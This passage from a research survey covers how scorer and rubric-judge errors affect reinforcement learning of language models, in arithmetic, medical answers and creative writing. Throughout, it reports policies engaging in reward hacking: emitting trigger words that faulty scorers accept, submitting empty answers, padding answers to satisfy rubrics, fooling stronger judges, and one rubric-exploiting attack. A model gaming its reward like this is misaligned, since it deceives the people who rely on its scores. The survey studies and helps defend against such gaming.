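Gupta and Joshi attribute the second result to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. That does not fit the definition, because the conditional advantage is calculated from a perfect scorer's rewards and stays the same however often the error fires. A simpler explanation is the difference in reward. If the error fires half the time, a wrong answer with "python" gets an average reward of 0.5 and a right answer gets 1, so a model that can learn arithmetic does better by learning it. If the error always fires, both get 1, and inventing an output is easier than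 learning arithmetic.

This protection depends on the policy finding real successes early enough. The arithmetic models answered correctly about a fifth of the time from the start, but an agent that almost never builds a good house might settle on a failure with a reward of 0.5 long before it finds anything with a higher reward.

### What outside evidence can fix

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that, in general, even a cleverer agent cannot work out for itself which rewards are false. In their theory, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, and the two can differ in *corrupt* states. One of their examples is a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

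The proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. No strategy can be safe without some assumption about where the corruption is.

Assuming that corruption is rare does not help much. Even if at most two states are corrupt, an agent that tries to infer the true reward can end up in the worst state. If 100 states might be corrupt, its average loss per step can approach 0.99 out of 1. Everitt and colleagues constructed this as a worst case, but training tends to move towards it because the agent seeks states with high observed reward, including corrupt ones.

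The agent can learn the true rewards if it gets evidence about each state from other states. If at most q states are corrupt, it is enough for each state to have a report from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, because most of those reports will then be correct. A person in a laboratory who watches a recording of the agent's attempt provides the first kind of report.

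Everitt and colleagues also studied an agent that gets no outside evidence but optimises less hard, picking at random among all states with a high observed reward instead of going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average loss is at most about 0.06. This result assumes that good states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state. Occasional random actions don't give the same protection, because they can lead straight back to the corrupt state.

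Egashira and colleagues tested outside evidence by replacing the faulty scorer with the perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect scorer in one step out of ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed, though a little more slowly, and they had to use the perfect scorer in every second step to prevent the collapse.

In most cases, the models kept including the trigger but also learned to do the sum correctly, which satisfied both scorers. The faulty scorer then accepted every answer and provided no learning signal, so all further learning came from the steps with the perfect scorer. A measured false positive rate of nearly 1 can therefore coexist with good performance, so it helps to track true success as well.

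### Auditing the policy's own attempts

On a creative task, the outside evidence will usually come from a person or a much stronger model, and there will be enough to check only a sample of outputs. The experiments above suggest how to use it.

The audit should sample from the policy being trained, and it should be repeated. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a scorer without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's mistakes but only 17% of a stronger model's. Two measurements may be too few to catch a problem in time, since the near-miss error spread to almost every wrong answer in about 50 steps. An early audit can also miss a rare rewarded failure. If the failure makes up 1% of attempts, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

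The next job is to sort the errors by cause, since the cause largely decides whether the policy can make use of them.

| Cause | Test | Can the policy produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts unfinished attempts | Cut recordings of successes short | Usually, by stopping early |
| Scorer ignores order | Swap two steps in a recording | Usually, by doing the easiest step first |
| Scorer responds to a word or an image | Compare accepted failures with rejected ones | Yes, if some attempts already contain it |
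| Reference answer is wrong | Check the reference again | Only on that question |
| Scorer fails on certain tasks or scenes | Compare error rates between them | Not if the policy cannot choose them |
| Policy can change the scorer's files | Review what the policy has access to | Yes |

Asking the scorer to describe the scene can help explain a wrong score. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot 2 points out of 5 even though the robot had pulled the drawer open, and Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe such videos in detail to check whether it was reporting events that hadn't happened. A scorer that describes the scene incorrectly may need a better camera angle or more training, but one that describes it correctly and still gives the wrong score may only need a clearer instruction.

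An above-average score for any kind of failure is an early warning that the policy may produce it more often. Suppose 1,000 attempts at building a house have an average score of 0.30, but the 40 that end with a wall filling the screen average 0.50. If a person watches those 40 recordings and finds no real houses, the designer should fix the scorer before training continues. If most of them show good houses, the more likely risk is a plateau.

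A failure that the scorer rewards does not always become more common during training. The program tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* accepted some wrong programs, and they stayed fixed, so the policy could have learned to exploit them. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that the share of undeserved reward did not grow over 800 steps. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might have found more of the gaps in the tests.

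Wrong reference answers can harm training even when the model doesn't exploit them. In another experiment the survey covers, researchers replaced reference answers with mistakes the model tended to make. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the type of outcome depends on the structure of the errors, and its severity depends on their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, as long as J is positive. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. The policy's existing behavior determines whether it finds the trigger, and exploitation is more likely when legitimately earned reward is scarce. They found the same pattern with language model judges, some of which approve answers with no content. In one experiment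 with such a judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers. Policies trained on rubrics have also exploited their judges.

The evidence for these conclusions is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few trained a model larger than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several of the main results each come from a single run. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and found the same types of outcome each time. However, they wrote the scorer's errors themselves, one or two at a time, whereas a real scorer for houses or stories is likely to have many errors that nobody has listed. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training,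 each on one task or a few models.

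## Writing rubrics and choosing a judge for open-ended answers

Nobody has an exact check for good medical advice, so training on medical questions usually relies on a language model judge that marks each answer against a rubric. A policy can exploit both the judge's errors and specification errors in the rubric.

### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge's verdict gₖ is 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts like this:

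R = [Σ wₖ · gₖ (positive criteria) + Σ |wₖ| · (1 − gₖ) (negative criteria)] / Σ |wₖ| (all criteria)

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria it meets and the negative criteria it avoids. Dividing that sum by the total weight of all the criteria keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose the question is at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, an injury caused by a pull on the arm.

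| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it is most common between ages 1 and 4 | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| States that cases peak between ages 2 and 3 | +3 | No | 0 |
| Explains that the ligament is still loose at that age | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Gives treatment advice that nobody asked for | −4 | Yes | 0 |

The reward is 7/14, or 0.50. Without the treatment advice it would be 11/14, or 0.79. If the judge wrongly credited the second criterion, the original answer would get 10/14, or 0.71.

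An empty answer would get 4/14, or 0.29, for avoiding the treatment advice. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts the negative points and divides only by the maximum positive points, so an empty answer gets 0 and the answer in the table gets 3/10. The choice between the two scores makes no difference in GRPO, because for any one prompt each score is a shifted and rescaled version of the other.

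If the judge's errors are random, with the same error rates for every criterion, the average difference in reward between two answers shrinks by the factor J, as it does for a single yes-or-no reward. But judges' errors on rubrics tend to follow patterns.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, avoided negative weights by wording pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation". They also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10, which produced slightly better results overall than the weighted sum. The weighted sum, however, records which criteria earned the reward, so an auditor can check each one.

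### Writing the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The criteria were meant to draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality (including common mistakes), give the essentials more weight, and make sense individually. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
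|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model with a good reference answer can therefore write rubrics about as useful as those people write. HealthBench may favour rubric training because it also scores answers with rubrics. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

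Some criteria are impossible to mark consistently. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed about 6% of the criteria in existing rubrics as ambiguous or unverifiable. They excluded matters of taste, criteria that combined several independent conditions, and criteria that depended on missing information. For example, a judge can't check whether an answer uses the "most up-to-date" facts unless the criterion gives a date.

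### How accurate judges are

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 human-labelled criteria, some for research reports and others for full records of coding agents at work. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

| Judge | Reports: balanced accuracy | J | Coding: balanced accuracy | J |
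|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 0.89 | 86.5% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 0.83 | 89.4% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 0.76 | 71.6% | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 0.03 | 61.7% | 0.23 |

The best judges did about as well as human labellers, two groups of whom agreed with each other on 90.4% of the criteria. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was nearly as good as the large ones at judging reports but fell far behind on code, possibly because the coding records were about seven times as long as the reports. A judge therefore needs testing on outputs as long as those it will mark.

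A judge also needs testing on good answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges from different companies agreed on 78.5% of verdicts on research reports, and their chance-corrected agreement was lowest on the best system's reports.

Marking all the criteria in one call is cheaper than marking each in its own call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found only small differences in accuracy between the two methods, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a shift of less than 1.5 points. But Peng and colleagues, whose judges read much longer outputs, report that marking the criteria together reduced accuracy.

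### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts to see how a judge's errors affect training. Their reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares candidate judges' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers, as percentages of all verdicts.

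| Judge | Medical: wrongly accepted | Medical: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

In the same paper, the untrained model's answers to 500 medical prompts earned about 29% of the rubric weight. If about 29% of the criteria in the table were truly met, GPT-4o-mini had a false positive rate of 0.15 and a false negative rate of 0.23, which gives an estimated J of 0.62. The estimate for GPT-OSS-120B is about 0.82.

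GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. If the weak judge's errors had been random, its J of 0.62 would only have slowed learning, but the reward it gave kept rising while the panel's score stalled. On medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

Their *exploitation rate* measures how much of the apparent progress is false. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not at the previous checkpoint. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the newly credited criteria had a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejected criteria worth 13, the rate would be 65%.

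| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points with the weak medical judge. The rate can rise either because the judge wrongly gives credit more often or because the policy has few real improvements left to make, so it is best read alongside the panel's score.

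Scores on HealthBench, which a different model graded, also declined. The medical policy started at 0.214. With the weak judge, it peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, still well above its starting score. It lost 19% of its gain, based on the paper's listed scores, though the paper's text gives 25%. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits, and another model sorted the explanations. Three failures recurred:

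- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion. It might credit "states the peak age and explains why" to an answer that only states the age.
- In 34.6%, it treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, for example by inferring loose ligaments from a remark that young joints are delicate.
- In 29.4%, it matched too loosely, for example by accepting "toddlers" for "between ages 2 and 3".

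The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Both judges already had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, so splitting compound criteria seems a better remedy than repeating the instruction.

### What a panel can establish

A panel of models can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1, a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored 80, about the same as the panel members' 79 to 81, and the weak judge was only about five points behind, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Yet each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so the three probably share some mistakes.

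Counting only unanimous rejections gives a more conservative estimate of the exploitation rate. *RubricEval* (2026) found that when four judges agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. On disputed criteria, accuracy reached only 85.4%, even after two more models reviewed the judges' reasons.

Those results come from existing answers, but a policy in training can move towards answers that fool the reference as well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with small judges eventually earned very high rewards from them. When a stronger judge scored the policies' answers, the scores collapsed if the small judge had marked answers without reasoning first, and declined more gently if it had reasoned. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained with reasoning judges that learned to write answers that fooled the stronger judge too. People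 therefore need to read at least a sample of the final answers.

### When the rubric is the problem

To look for specification error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7:

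| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose. In the nursemaid's elbow example, an answer could get full marks despite any number of false statements about elbows, because no criterion covers them.

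This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train on a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline disappeared. The comparison also depends on the panel's instructions. Panel members had no rubric for each prompt, but they had to rate conciseness and count false claims, and their instructions favoured a short accurate answer over a long one with several errors. A patient might mind the length less than the panel did, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to excuse.

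Compared with the weak judge, the strong one still reduced the drop in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science.

A rubric can also contain a mistake. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. A model's rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", although a lack of evidence does not show that the drug has no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

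Across 150 such questions, the attack succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. It never succeeded on a harder set of 45 questions when the rubrics followed a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims. Having a model attack a rubric before training takes little effort and can find mistakes, but the success rate is uncertain. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, changing only the set-up of the model that checked for dishonesty raised it from 33% to 76%.

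### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt. At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers when it doesn't see the rubric:

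gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

A token is a word or part of one. If the averages are −0.95 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, the gap is −0.35. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same answers with or without the rubric.

This works because a model that sees the rubric already follows it well. On medical prompts, the untrained model scored 0.75 when shown the rubric and 0.25 without it. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak judge, so it was a stable target.

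In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. With the weak judges, the training reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. But the gain from stopping on time was modest. Across three sizes of medical policy, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while choosing it by the training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81.

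The gap can't reveal specification error, because it is measured against an answer that follows the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet this was the policy whose answers the panel liked less than the untrained model's.

### Changing the criteria during training

A criterion such as "well organized" may appear in hundreds of rubrics, and a policy can satisfy it every time by opening with a tidy list. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

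They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, scored the policy on separate benchmarks. The table gives the average of these scores for steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Policy | Medical: none dropped | 30% | 50% | Science: none dropped | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
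| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science questions, the 8B policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points, while the one trained with half the criteria dropped peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would therefore have produced a higher-scoring policy than continuing to train with dropout, but finding that peak requires tracking the stronger judge's score.

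Most of these figures come from single runs, and the one setting that was repeated gave noticeably different scores. The 4B medical policy scored 26.2% with half the criteria dropped, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%, no better than the run without dropout. The science results for the 8B policy are more convincing, because the differences are larger and both dropout rates gave similar gains.

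At 60% dropout, the 8B medical policy did slightly worse than with no dropout. Putting more weight on the criteria that best distinguished the answers also lowered its score by 1.2 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout mainly adds noise to the reward of answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, but they regard this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* removes similar criteria together, so the whole requirement disappears half the time. It raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain came from the 4B medical setting, where repeated runs differed by more than 2.8 points.

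*Rubric Curriculum RL* also varies the criteria, gradually introducing new ones while the judge compares answers in pairs. Its policies kept improving past 1,000 steps, whereas the baselines stalled or collapsed within a few hundred.

### Inserting known biases into a judge

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows in advance which errors a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added an error of their own:

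reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a set format, a warm closing phrase and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had raised the reward clearly above the ordinary score and the feature had become common in top-scoring answers.

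The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones. The last column gives the policy's score on a benchmark after training.

| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: no bonus | n/a | n/a | 33.3 |
| Instructions: words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
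| Instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench: no bonus | n/a | n/a | 47.4 |
| HealthBench: closing phrase | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench: words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench: self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

The policy never exploited the other two combinations, probably because it rarely produced those features. Features that already went with good answers tended to spread sooner. Self-praise took longest to spread and did the most damage, leaving both policies below the 31.7 and 42.8 they scored before training. The trigger phrases in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments showed a similar pattern.

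An error can therefore be harmful even if exploitation starts late, and a test that ended at step 400 would have missed both cases of self-praise. For the words on HealthBench, exploitation began earlier with a larger bonus, at step 70 with a bonus of 1 compared with step 133 with a bonus of 0.3.

These runs used one small policy and one deliberate error at a time, with a bonus worth half the maximum score. The ordinary judge surely had its own biases. When two of the researchers scored answers from 24 evaluation steps, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale of 0 to 1.

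Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for exploitation. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the bonus. By comparing answers from different stages of training, it detected all six cases and dated their start to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents per run. Two simpler monitors that examined each checkpoint separately missed three of the six. The test included only runs with exploitation, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown.

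## Rewarding creative writing

A rubric for a story can list fewer facts that an expert could confirm than a rubric for a medical answer can, and two careful readers may disagree about whether the story is good. A designer therefore has to decide whose judgment counts as correct before measuring how accurate a scorer of stories is.

### What the scorer estimates when readers disagree

The better of two stories can be defined as the one most readers in a chosen group prefer. Suppose that for every pair of stories, 70% of these readers prefer one and 30% prefer the other. Two readers picked at random then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. A perfect scorer, which always picks the majority's favourite, agrees with a single reader on 70% of pairs, more often than readers agree with each other. No scorer can exceed 70% when tested against single readers' choices.

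If the minority is a different set of people each time, a reward based on one random reader's choice has random errors. Both error rates are 0.30 and J is 0.40, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. But if the same people always dislike twist endings, the disagreement is a difference in taste, so collecting more votes won't remove it and the designer has to choose which readers to please.

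Measured agreement varies widely. The figures below come from *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), *RAVEL* (2026), which hired 36 writing experts, and the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), which covers two older tests. For kappa and alpha, which correct for chance, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected from guessing.

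| Test | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories, 100 samples | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| Model-written texts (*RAVEL*) | Kappa 0.71 | n/a |
| Psychological Depth Scale | Alpha 0.72 | Correlation 0.51 |
| Torrance Tests of Creative Writing | Kappa 0.41 | Correlation near 0 |

For yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers, a kappa of 0.41 means that two experts agree about 70% of the time. If the experts split in the same proportion on every question, a perfect scorer would match a single expert only 82% of the time. The near-zero correlation is far below that limit, but it was measured with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, which are long out of date.

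The survey also found that model ratings are reliable for ranking story-writing systems but only weakly or moderately reliable for single stories. This is a problem for GRPO, which has to rank a handful of stories written for the same prompt. Rating errors average out when a system is judged on hundreds of stories, but they can easily change the order of stories in a group of eight.

An overall agreement figure also doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model scored stories without being told who had written them. The model's scores differed from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity, and it favoured stories written by models. A policy trained on such a judge already sounds like a model, and could earn reward for that.

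*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested standard reward models on 1,800 pairs in which both texts were grammatical, accurate and similar in length. Without these easy clues, the models did little better than guessing. A judge's reported confidence can help identify bad verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge agreed with people 92.8% of the time when its reported confidence was highest, and at about chance level when it was low. But keeping only the confident verdicts leaves mostly easy comparisons.

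### Three ways to score a story

A *preference model* learns from pairs of stories in which readers preferred one. It gives each story its own score r, and converts the scores of stories A and B into a probability that readers prefer A:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When a reader chooses story A over story B, training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of that choice. This raises A's score and lowers B's. If 70% of readers choose A, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 higher than B, because P is then 0.70. The difference in scores therefore estimates the share of readers who prefer A, not how much better they find it. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) adds that such a score comes without reasons, which makes its systematic errors harder to find.

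In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained preference models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to a shared prompt and readers vote on the results. A story can collect more votes just by being online longer, so they kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. The more popular story was longer in 65% of these pairs, so they discarded pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular. When they skipped this last step in a test, the preference models strongly favored longer stories.

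On 2,480 newer pairs of stories, the best trained scorer picked the more popular story 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested, did so 73% of the time. Training a scorer to write out its reasons before choosing lowered accuracy to 72%.

People wrote all of those stories, but during training the scorer would judge stories written by a model. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, then showed readers the stories that the scorer ranked best and worst for each prompt. Readers preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. Part of the drop may come from disagreement among readers, since even a perfect scorer would reach only 60% if a typical pair split them 60 to 40. The scorer was close to chance on four of five other writing benchmarks, which consist mostly of edited model text.

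The second design is a judge that compares two drafts. In GRPO, a draft's reward can be the share of the other drafts in its group that it beats, so a draft that beats five of seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 verdicts, while marking each draft separately takes eight. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, training with comparisons took about six times as long. Comparisons also keep a group's average reward at one half, however good the policy becomes, so the researchers had to track progress against a fixed opponent.

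The third design scores a draft against a reference text for the same prompt. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Liang, Li and colleagues) gives the example of a prompt for a 66-word petition to save *The Exorcist*, a cancelled television series. One answer supported the petition in 58 words, and a human rated it 4 out of 5. Another took 688 words to explain that nobody can save a work of fiction, and was rated 1. ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequences a draft shares with the reference, gave the two answers similar scores of 0.08 and 0.06, and a general reward model preferred the lower-rated one.

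The paper's own scorer, PrefBERT, is a small model trained on pairs of answers and references, each rated from 1 to 5. It gave the two answers 0.82 and 0.45. The researchers used its scores as the reward to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the 3-billion-parameter model above the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, while models trained on ROUGE-L scored lower than they had before training. People also preferred answers from the models trained with PrefBERT to answers from models trained on word overlap, but most of the data were explanations and general instructions, not stories.

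### Bringing back an exact check

Three recent methods replace the question of whether a text is good with one that a program can answer, but each still depends on an estimate.

| Method | What a program checks exactly | What remains an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Whether the model picked the text labelled as better | Whether the label is right, and whether better choosing leads to better writing |
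| Reference keywords | Whether a draft contains chosen keywords in order and follows a format | Whether those features make a draft good |
| Spy game | Whether a vote names the player with the incomplete prompt | Whether votes fall on the weaker stories |

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns about 20,000 preference pairs into multiple-choice questions. The model reads a prompt and two responses in random order, reasons about them and picks one. It receives a reward of 1 if it picks the response labeled as preferred.

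They also dropped questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. This removes trivial questions, but it may raise the share of wrong or disputed labels among the rest, because a good model's answers often don't match such labels.

Models trained only on these questions began to write much shorter responses. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added an ordinary reward-model score on a small set of general prompts, with a weight of 0.1. The final method therefore still uses a learned scorer. These are its results on Creative Writing V3, a benchmark that relies on a model judge:

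| Model | Before training | Reward model only | Multiple choice with a small reward-model term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 55.6 | 69.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.7 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 53.1 | 57.7 | 57.4 |

The method helped the two models that reason before answering, but not the third. Extra preference data alone can't explain the gain, since the first model scored only 58.3 when trained directly on the same pairs with DPO, a method that needs no separate scorer. The main results include no blind human reading.

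In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build their check from reference texts. GPT-4o-mini writes the references, lists the key points that an answer should cover and extracts keywords for each point. The reward for a point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that the draft and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the longer keyword list.

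Suppose the reference mentions a storm, a lighthouse, a letter and a brother, in that order. A draft that mentions the letter before the lighthouse matches three of the four in order and gets 0.75. A draft that goes through the full list twice has eight keywords, so it gets 4/8, or 0.50. The program averages this score over all key points, using the best match among three references for each. It then averages the result with a style score from short programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that check features such as length and headings.

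Counting keywords without regard to order or repetition is just as exact, but it worked much worse. The policy wrote long answers to hit as many keywords as possible, and its average on five benchmarks was 17.8, compared with 31.1 under the full reward. Qwen2.5-3B scored 9.6 before training, 28.8 with a learned reward model, and 28.3 with GPT-4o-mini marking a checklist. GPT-4.1-mini scored most of these benchmarks, which test general instruction following, not creative writing. These results have no blind human check either.

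The third method is a game called SpyRL. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, have five copies of a model each write a story. Four see the whole prompt, and the fifth, the spy, sees one with 20% hidden. The published instructions for players describe a harder version, in which the spy sees no prompt. The players then read all five stories and vote on who the spy is. The spy's identity is known, so the reward for voting correctly is exact.

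The reward for writing is an estimate because it depends on how many votes a story attracts, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable". Suppose the spy gets three votes and one honest writer gets two. With both weights in the formula set to 1, the spy's reward is −2.5, that honest writer's is −0.875, and the other three writers get 1.125 each. The two mistaken votes count in full against a writer who had the whole prompt.

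The voters also have instructions to look for shallow stories, weak structure and clichés, which makes them learned judges with a short rubric. However, training against the known spy keeps improving them. When Wang and colleagues froze the voters in a mathematics version of the game, progress soon stalled.

They trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with the untrained model and with models trained by two other self-training methods, R-Zero and Absolute Zero. Ten doctoral students ranked the stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the SpyRL model won.

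| Opponent | WritingPrompts: GPT-4o | WritingPrompts: blind readers | WritingBench: GPT-4o | WritingBench: blind readers |
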